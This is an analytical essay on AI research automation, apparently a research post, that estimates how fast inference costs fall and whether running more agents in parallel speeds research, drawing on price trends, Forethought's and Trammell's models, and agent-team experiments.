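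Gundlach and colleagues separate some of these parts. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore treat the gap between the price trend for all models and the trend for open models as the effect of shrinking margins. For hardware, they assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The 5.3-fold fall on GPQA Diamond is then the product of 1.43 for hardware, 1.16 for margins and 3.2 for everything else. On the mathematics test, the corresponding factors are 1.43, 2.5 and 3.3.

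Gundlach and colleagues call the remainder algorithmic progress. It includes serving improvements, but also better training data, distillation (training a small model on the output of a larger one) and mixture-of-experts designs. Tadepalli combines the figure of 3.2 with three estimates of how quickly training, rather than inference, became more efficient:

- Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed in early training for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.
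- In image recognition, it halved every nine months.
- A study that retrained old language-model designs with and without individual innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, which leaves 2.6-fold over the whole period.

The next table shows what each estimate includes.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Hardware | Margins | Better or smaller models | Serving |
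|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, five benchmarks | 13-fold | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all frontier models, GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, open models | 4.6-fold | yes | little | yes | yes |
| The same, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | no | little | yes | yes |
| Early training of language models | 2.7-fold | no | no | yes | no |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | no | no | yes | no |
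| Language-model training, gains independent of scale | 1.09-fold | no | no | yes | no |

No row isolates serving, so its share of the 3.2 could be large or close to nothing. That share is hard to estimate from the prices of closed models, because Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of an existing closed model. If a developer makes such a model cheaper to serve, the price stays the same and the developer's profit rises. The price of a given score falls instead when a new model appears, and the new model is mainly a product of training. GPT‑5.6 Luna's extremely low price on GPQA Diamond is therefore not evidence that anyone found a better way to serve models. Pricing habits may be changing, since PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks.

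The hardware adjustment is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB300 chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought 2.3 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s. The difference between generations may be larger for agents, because they depend so much on memory. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (November 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Using this index, Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic.

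On those figures, each unit of arithmetic supported 1.77 times as many agents as a year before because the hardware was better balanced. If the cost of inference had followed the index, the yearly hardware factor would be about 2.5 instead of 1.43. Dividing the factor of 4.6 for open models by 2.5 leaves 1.8 for models and serving together. This correction is rough, because the index covers a later period and much longer contexts than a science question needs, but it suggests that hardware could explain a good part of what now counts as algorithmic progress.

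On Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index predicts. The index's ratio of eight H200s to one GB300 still holds if the H200 falls short by the same proportion, but the ratio is closer to four if the H200 performs as predicted.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their figure of 3.2 with a study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency from better models between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for hardware. They present the two as similar, but a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

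To measure serving alone, a researcher would have to keep the model, the chip and the speed per user the same and change only the software. The research firm SemiAnalysis already runs tests that could be used this way, and repeats them whenever new serving software comes out. In its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, a GB300 processes 8,047 tokens a second on an agentic coding test while each user receives 50 tokens a second. The associated costs are per million total tokens, including input, so dividing 8,047 by 50 would overstate the number of agents. A few years of such results for one model on one chip would give the growth rate that the serving loop depends on.

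### The newest models cost more to run

The estimates so far hold capability fixed, but developers use their newest models for research, and those have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record scores came from larger models that reasoned at greater length. The exact rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders, but costs rose on all three benchmarks studied.

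The best result can cost more even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the improvement among frontier models with higher spending per question. The share was less than a fifth for the mathematics competition and for SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of tasks from SWE-bench.

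Agents add to the cost because they call a model many times. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, mentions 20 to 100 turns per task and reports that running the talk's full set of benchmarks on Opus 4.8 cost more than $4,000. The cost of training frontier language models has also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

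A research team can use cheap models for routine work and keep the newest ones for hard problems. Suppose a project costs $100, with $90 going to routine tasks that an older model can do and $10 to hard tasks that need the best model available. After a year, the routine tasks cost 13 times less, or about $7, while the hard ones cost three times as much, or $30. The project now costs $37, which makes it 2.7 times cheaper rather than 13 times. If the same trends continue for another year and the division of tasks does not change, the routine tasks will cost about 50 cents and the hard ones $90, bringing the total back up to about $90.50.

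A real developer would avoid much of that second increase, because by the second year a cheap model could do some tasks that needed the best model in the first. How fast research gets cheaper therefore depends on how quickly tasks move from expensive models to cheap ones. The more expensive model should also do better work, which this example leaves out. Still, benchmark prices don't justify assuming that a developer's agents multiply by 13 each year. They would grow that fast only if the developer kept capability at last year's level and also got the full benefit of cheaper hardware, which it can't get with a fixed stock of chips.

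### Where serving improvements run out

A kernel that reaches 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast. In general:

largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ share of the maximum already reached

Each step towards the maximum also brings a smaller speedup. Going from 50% to 75% of the maximum speeds up the kernel by a factor of 1.5, going from 75% to 90% by a further 1.2, and going from 90% to 95% by less than 1.06. In Epoch AI's fit, servers reach 65% of their maximum arithmetic rate and 30% of their maximum bandwidth, so perfect software would speed up arithmetic by a factor of 1.5 and data movement by 3.3.

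Shorter number formats have a similar limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces storage by a factor of four at most, and by about 3.6 with a format like NVFP4, which also has to store scaling factors. A developer can make this reduction only once, and the weights of Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch's example, are already at 4 bits.

Savings are also limited because a session's bill is the sum of several costs, and lowering one leaves the others unchanged. In the *TraceLab* sessions, free output would reduce the estimated bill by only 11.2%. Cached tokens made up 59.5% of the bill. Halving their price would reduce the bill by a factor of 1.42, a second halving by a further factor of 1.27, and a third by 1.16. If cached tokens were free, the other 40.5% of the bill would remain, which limits the total gain to a factor of 2.5. These estimates use list prices, and a provider's own costs may be distributed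 differently.

Some methods get around one of these limits. Speculative decoding reads the weights less often per token, and a server that reads only the most relevant parts of a cache moves less data. But every token still requires some arithmetic that serving software cannot remove without changing what the model computes.

Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 give a rough estimate of this final limit. The 72-chip rack needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic to process 800,000 input tokens, so at full speed it could process about 8 million a second. Epoch's realistic estimate for output was 400,000 tokens a second. If the rack could generate output tokens as efficiently as it processes input tokens, and had no input to process, it would generate 20 times as many tokens a second.

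No real server would come close to that limit, since attention to long contexts needs extra arithmetic and processing new input always takes some time. Servers probably fall further below the limit when they run agents than when they handle ordinary requests because, as SemiAnalysis points out, serving agents also depends on how well the whole system routes conversations and moves caches. These inefficiencies give engineers more to improve, but they don't raise the limit.

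If serving improvements alone had to lower costs 3.2-fold a year, they would reach the full 20-fold gain in about two and a half years. Costs can keep falling at that pace for longer only if developers keep finding models that need less computation for the same work.

### How limited gains can look like an explosion

If every source of savings has a limit, the loop can speed up for a while and then stop. Suppose a developer could make its agents at most 256 times cheaper to run on the same chips, or eight doublings of efficiency, with a factor of 20 from serving and about 13 from smaller models. Suppose also that agents do all the research, that each doubling of efficiency doubles their number, and that the first doubling takes a year. The returns to research, r, start at 2 and, as in Forethought's model, fall by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero at the limit.

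| Doubling | r at the start | Months needed | Agents afterwards, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 12.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 128 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 11.0 | 256 |

For the first three years, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The pace levels off with the sixth doubling, and after less than five years there are no improvements left to find. Someone who extrapolated from the first three years would wrongly predict an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of growth spurt, in which a feedback loop stops sustaining its own acceleration because its strength changes along the way.

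The developer ends the period with 256 times as many agents as it started with, which can work on other problems, including how to train better models. A rapid gain in serving efficiency could therefore start a second loop even though the first has ended.

In the table, r declines smoothly, but real savings vary widely in size, and agents will probably find the easy ones first. A developer that has never optimized its serving software may get a threefold gain within weeks, as Cloudflare and Z.ai did, and then spend months gaining another few percent. To outsiders, those first weeks could look like the start of an explosion.

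### The case for much more room

People who expect large further gains can accept all these limits, because each applies to a particular model. A new model that does the same work with less computation also raises the number of tokens a perfect server could produce.

The price of GPQA Diamond answers fell 725-fold in those 18 months, and dividing out the other gains gives an estimate of how much better models contributed. If hardware and margins improved at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found on the mathematics test, they account for a factor of 6.7. Even if serving had improved by the full factor of 20, which is far more than anyone has measured, these gains would together account for a factor of 134 and leave a factor of more than five for the model. With a more plausible serving gain of three, the model would account for a factor of 36.

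New model designs have already changed how far costs can fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open models, mixture-of-experts designs were the cheapest way to reach high scores on GPQA Diamond, while models that use all their weights for every token stopped improving at around 60% correct. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were also newer and may have had better training data. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to keep matching the current frontier quickly.

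Forethought considered how far running costs could fall without smarter models. Under the scaling rules that developers use to balance a model's size against its training data, a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of the same quality only two to four times cheaper to run. But developers can also cut running costs by distilling models, removing unneeded weights, sending easy tasks to smaller models and managing caches better. Taking all this into account, Forethought put r for running costs alone at roughly 1 to 2.

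Forethought's estimate of the total room for improvement is much larger, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It covers gains in how efficiently an AI system learns, starting from the first system that can fully automate AI research. Forethought assumes that training this system takes about 10²⁸ operations and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ while the person grows up and learns a profession, so the system would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought puts this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

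The rest comes from ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| Learning only what matters for the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| No biological constraints on the learning process | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 |
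| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low estimates multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Forethought lowered the high figure to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

The largest entry depends on an analogy with language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. If the rules for language models applied to the brain, a much smaller network trained on much more data could perform as well with 30,000 times less computation. Forethought concedes that the brain may follow quite different rules and that the whole estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. Most of the other entries are judgments not based on measurements.

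Such large gains have little historical support. When Forethought published its estimate in 2025, its best example was a gain of two orders of magnitude in three years for training a model as good as GPT-2. By 2026 that gain had reached a factor of 700, or just under three orders of magnitude in seven years. The bottom of Forethought's range is about twice as many orders of magnitude.

Forethought's range describes improvements in capability for the same training computation, not reductions in the cost of running an agent or in the computation needed for the same capability. How many more agents these improvements would provide depends on how the developer uses them. Forethought quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective training compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably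 more capable. On that estimate, the low end of the range would provide 1,000 times as many agents. Without any acceleration, a thousandfold increase would take about six years at 3.2-fold a year.

The comparison with the brain is much stronger evidence for more efficient learning than for more efficient thinking. Forethought's calculation assumes that the first fully automated researcher already needs no more computation than a human expert while it works. On that assumption, the brain is not evidence that running the AI could take even less computation. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 suggest that it can write a working day's worth of tokens with hundreds of times fewer operations than a brain performs in a day. If those tokens were as useful as human thoughts, GPT-5 would already need far less computation than the brain to do the same work.

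Price data weakly suggest that costs have less room to fall at any one level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The slowdown that Emberson and Roodman found, from 66% to 32% a quarter, fits this pattern. Developers may be approaching the smallest model that can do the older tasks, or margins on those tasks may have no further to fall. Either way, most of the rapid decline happens soon after a capability first appears, so rapid decline can continue only as long as new capabilities keep arriving.

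Forecasts of how long the loop could run differ accordingly. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Forethought expects at least several orders of magnitude. In its central case, r starts at 1.2 with 11 orders of magnitude of progress left and drops below one after a sixth of them. Progress would then speed up over slightly less than two orders of magnitude and slow down over the remaining nine.

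## Whether more agents at once produce more research

A developer that doubles its agents may not double its pace of research, because some of the extra agents will repeat work others are doing. In Tadepalli's model, the exponent λ describes this loss, which economists call the duplication penalty. If research effort grows by some factor, the rate of progress grows by that factor raised to the power λ. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of agents multiplies the rate of progress by 1.41, and having 100 times as many agents multiplies it by 10.

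| λ | Twice the agents | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |

### How large the penalty is

No one has a good measurement of λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but they note that λ is hard to separate from the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If progress barely speeds up when a field hires more people, researchers may be duplicating each other's work, or the remaining problems may be harder. Forethought's median of 0.3 is lower partly because it also accounts for experiments being scarce.

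The penalty may also grow with the population. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers would do the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide. Progress would then move from the upper rows of the table to the lower ones as the population grew.

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency returns already includes the penalty that applied to human researchers, because it comes from past growth in efficiency and staff. If λ was 0.75 for people and is 0.5 for agents, the returns fall to 0.71 and the loop slows down. If agents duplicate no work, the returns rise to 1.43. The break-even λ for agents is about 0.70, so a slightly larger penalty for agents than for people would stop the acceleration.

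Returns may diminish more slowly when adding AI agents than when adding human researchers. When a field of human researchers grows quickly, it often has to hire less able people and pay higher wages. Both reduce the research that each extra dollar buys, which can look like duplicated work. Neither problem arises with copies of a model, since the thousandth is as able as the first and costs no more to run.

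Larger groups can even be more productive per person. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents with shared rewards, cites research finding that the number of patents a city produces grows with its population to the power of about 1.15. At that rate, a city ten times as large would produce about 14 times as many patents. But large cities also attract inventive people, and two patents can describe similar inventions.

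### What copies have in common

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives reasons to expect both more and less duplication among AI researchers. He notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model also share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

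If copies of an agent share biases, the best idea from 100 copies could be worse on average than the best from ten independent researchers. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution and the developer uses only the best one. The best of ten independent ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. Suppose also that three quarters of the variance comes from biases that all copies share. Those biases raise or lower every copy's idea together, so choosing the best one gains only half as much. The best of 100 copies' ideas is then on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for ten independent ideas.

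Trammell expects that developers could eventually use fine-tuning and continual learning to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but he considers AI teams' lack of diversity a severe limitation today.

Sharing notes does not always prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents rewrote a software library in assembly language and could see each other's attempts and notes. Two of them started from the same earlier version, chose the same next step and submitted it within about two minutes of each other, with identical scores. One agent noticed the overlap, but a second overlap soon followed. An agent had posted a note claiming the direction so that its teammates would avoid it, but the note helped only if a teammate reread it before choosing its next step.

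### A ceiling on working in parallel

Trammell's main argument is that no constant λ can describe a very large population, because under any positive value, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

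Two research teams may discover the same algorithm, so doubling the number of teams may not double their output the way doubling the number of factories doubles the output of robots. More researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", which includes simulators that let engineers test many designs at once and software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology.

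He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

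To illustrate these cases with the earlier formula for doubling times, suppose r is 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and each doubling gives the developer twice as many agents. Suppose also that only a limited number of agents can usefully work together, and that the developer already has that many. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so the pace depends on how fast that limit rises.

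| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 0.71 | 8 days |
| 1.6-fold | 0.88 | 2 months |
| 1.41-fold | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2-fold | 1.18 | 26 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases, and progress slows in the last one. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for r, the ceiling would have to rise 1.91-fold per doubling to keep the pace constant, so coordination would have to improve almost as fast as the population grows.

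The best reply draws on Trammell's own view that the change from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the number that can work together, because agents are so much easier to coordinate. Suppose the ceiling started at six times the current population and rose 1.6-fold each time efficiency doubled. The population would then reach it after eight doublings. In the earlier example, efficiency could rise at most 256-fold, which is eight doublings, so the ceiling would never matter. If the ceiling started at a hundred times the current population, reaching it would take about 20 doublings.

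Trammell agrees that such limits need not prevent or even delay an explosion. He believes a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organize them. AI systems could also speed up research by becoming smarter, without growing in number. He claims that historical data on efficiency and staff cannot settle the question alone because they don't show how fast the ceiling rises, which he says hardly anyone has studied.

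### Many weak researchers or one strong one

Tadepalli's objection that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford can also be examined statistically, assuming again that idea quality follows a normal distribution. About one idea in 44 is at least two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 is at least three above, and one in 3.5 million is at least five above. If a strong researcher's typical idea would be two standard deviations above a weak model's average, a few dozen copies of the model could match it. If the gap were five standard deviations, the developer would need millions of independent attempts and a way to recognize the best one.

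Experiments show that weak agents can sometimes replace strong ones when software can score their work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in areas including GPU kernels, machine learning, formal proofs and structural design. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could run a program that scored its solutions. Most agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams that shared a forum. Each team received the score of its best solution.

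A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. On eight tasks, Wang and colleagues compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy. The Qwen teams did better on four of the tasks. On a mathematical proof, eight teams, or 80 agents, scored 52.0, while the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. The stronger model's results varied little from run to run, so running it more times helped less.

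These prices probably favor the weaker model. Wang and colleagues priced the Qwen agents by GPU time and GPT-5.6 Sol by tokens, so the GPT-5.6 Sol price includes whatever profit OpenAI makes. A developer running its own frontier model would pay less. The tasks also have automatic scores, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without them, choosing the best team would be a separate problem. A developer may need months to learn which of a thousand research directions was right, whereas it can time a kernel in seconds.

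Better judgment can also feed back into research without more agents. *TasteVal* estimates the value of a model's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, as a multiplier on compute. Among recent models, this multiplier doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about as many points as a doubling of training compute has added in the past. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for an acceleration driven by taste alone. Changing the model's points per doubling of the multiplier from about 8 to 4.6 raised the share of simulations with such an acceleration from 51% to 88%. This result assumes that the recent trend continues throughout the forecast.

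### Faster copies

A faster copy finishes its work sooner without adding a colleague who might duplicate it. If nothing else slows the work down:

pace of research ∝ speed × copies^λ

At λ = 0.5, 100 copies at normal speed do research ten times as fast as one copy. Ten copies at ten times the speed produce the same number of tokens but do research 32 times as fast as one copy at normal speed.

Running each agent faster usually lowers a chip's total throughput, so a developer has to weigh speed against throughput. At λ = 0.5, making every agent twice as fast produces more research as long as total throughput falls by less than half. At λ = 0.75, throughput must fall by less than about a fifth. At λ = 1, any loss of throughput reduces research output. The larger the duplication penalty, the more a developer should favor serving methods that speed up each agent, such as speculative decoding,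 over those that only let more agents run at once.

Trammell notes that training runs and other experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each experiment.

Current agents also make poor use of extra time. On a machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that lone agents scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after 12, so doubling an agent's speed would in effect add 0.7 points to its six-hour score. Using a team of two agents for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points. On this task, adding a second agent helped much more than doubling the speed would, contrary to what the formula predicts.

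One reason may be that agents lose track of their work as their contexts fill up. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, gains usually leveled off after about nine hours. The agents then spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and similar experiments. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found a similar plateau, but progress resumed when teams of agents periodically discarded their old sessions. On one programming task, a team that did this finished 15% ahead of agents working separately. Extra speed should become more valuable if developers can keep agents from losing track of their work.

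### Agent teams with the same total compute

Many studies show that a group of 100 agents achieves more than a single agent, but the group also uses 100 times as much computing. A study has to hold the total budget fixed to show whether a developer should run more agents.

Wang and colleagues did this by having 100 agents work separately, as a single team, or as several smaller teams. They scored each arrangement by its best solution. Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher than 100 separate agents, averaged over the 12 tasks. The table shows the six tasks closest to AI research. The first three involve writing GPU kernels, so they are also the closest to the work that makes inference cheaper.

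| Task | One agent, average score | One team of ten, average score | Best of ten teams, compared with best of 100 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA Chunk Forward | 7.27 | 13.12 | +39.8% |
| SwinMLP BF16 | 3.58 | 6.74 | +32.5% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode | 0.724 | 1.334 | −7.9% |
| Graph Node Classification | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17.0% |
| MoE Load Balance | 0.566 | 0.643 | +9.2% |
| Active Learning | 0.451 | 0.530 | −1.6% |

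On all three kernel tasks, a team of ten scored 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as a lone agent. Each further speedup of a kernel is harder to find, so this ratio reflects both duplicated work and the growing difficulty of the problem. It therefore doesn't show that λ is around 0.27, the exponent that turns ten into 1.9.

Wang and colleagues ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four, the team of 100 scored lower than the team of 64. Ten teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30%. Agents in a team often copy whichever solution is ahead, which helps a small team but leaves a large one with few alternatives. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

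This looks like Trammell's ceiling, somewhere below 100 agents per team for this model. But each large team size had only one to five runs, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only unread posts and the newest ones. Better coordination software might well raise the ceiling. The developer can also avoid it by running separate teams, although each additional team adds less than the one before.

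How a team is organized matters as much as its size. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned all the work, results got worse. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could not read each other's findings. Assigned roles can help when agents also share what they learn. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had special roles and shared their experience produced kernels with 1.9 to 27.5% lower latency than agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9% lower latency than agents that shared experience without roles. The higher maximum in the second range implies that in at least one test, sharing without roles was worse than working independently.

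*AIRA_2* (2026) compares running more agents with running one agent for longer, using 30 machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own GPU, and the score was the system's percentile among the human entrants. With 24 GPU-hours, eight agents working for three hours reached the 59.9th percentile, while one agent working for 24 hours reached 56.8. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty of either score, but it widened to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. The eight agents built on each other's programs. When they couldn't share, they soon leveled off at about the score one agent reached alone.

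The paper fits a formula in which performance depends on log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1), where N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and γ and β are constants. With N × t fixed, the product is largest when the two factors are equal:

best number of agents = √(γ × GPU-hours ÷ β)

With the fitted constants, a budget of 100 GPU-hours is best spent on about seven agents, and 10,000 GPU-hours on about 74. A developer with twice the budget should run 1.4 times as many agents for 1.4 times as long. The experiment used at most eight agents, so the figure of 74 is a large extrapolation. Even within that range, going from four agents to eight changed little. After 72 hours, four agents had reached 76.5 and eight had reached 76.0.

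These agents also came with additional GPUs for experiments, so the results show little about the effect of adding agents while experimental compute stays fixed. *ENPIRE* (2026) found that more agents discovered good methods for controlling robots sooner, but it has the same limitation because each agent had its own robot. Adding agents alone may help less, since Qu and colleagues found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited their kernel search.

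Some research tasks gain nothing from more agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks. It didn't help on the one closest to AI research, which was to improve the training of a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams on scientific experiments and found that the largest team was never the best. On one biology task, the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine, though every team up to that size beat a lone agent.

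Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which larger and larger populations of agents work on one well-defined problem for a fixed period. Improving the training of NanoGPT would be one such problem. Researchers could see when additional agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. They would need to distinguish duplication from the problem getting harder, for example by measuring how long populations of different sizes take to reach the same result.

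*Agensh* (2026) has data of this kind for software rather than research. Its agents tried to reproduce existing programs, and tests measured how much of each program worked. On the document converter pandoc, eight agents passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by the 60-minute one and 128 by the 30-minute one. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. The checkpoints are too far apart for a precise value, and the true speedup could be as low as twofold, for a λ of 0.25. After six hours, the pass rate was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so the eightfold increase from 128 agents added about four percentage points.

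Researchers have run still larger groups, but without comparisons at equal compute. *Avalon-M1* reports that Anthropic scaled teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from one agent to 100 on 24-hour tasks and found diminishing returns. OpenAI's proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a group of around 10,000 agents running at once. No one tried the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how many were necessary. OpenAI's researchers also chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried insights from one group to another.

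### Results that people have to check

If agents produce more than people can evaluate, adding agents may increase output without advancing research. In a small example from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

In a larger study of software output, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Much of the additional code therefore did not lead to more finished products. The study covered people using AI tools, not autonomous research agents, but research projects also have later stages that faster coding does not speed up.

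OpenAI reported in the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Suppose a typical task takes six hours and half of all tasks need 30 minutes of a person's time. Each task then takes 15 minutes of human attention on average, so one person can keep at most 24 agents busy. Cheaper inference would not raise that limit, which would rise only if agents needed help less often or if other AI systems could provide it.

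Some research fields may soon face this problem on a much larger scale. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that AI developers will run agents across whole fields of research, probably starting with mathematics, and doubts that the research community will be able to sort the output. Formal proofs and kernels are partial exceptions, because software can check a proof or time a kernel.
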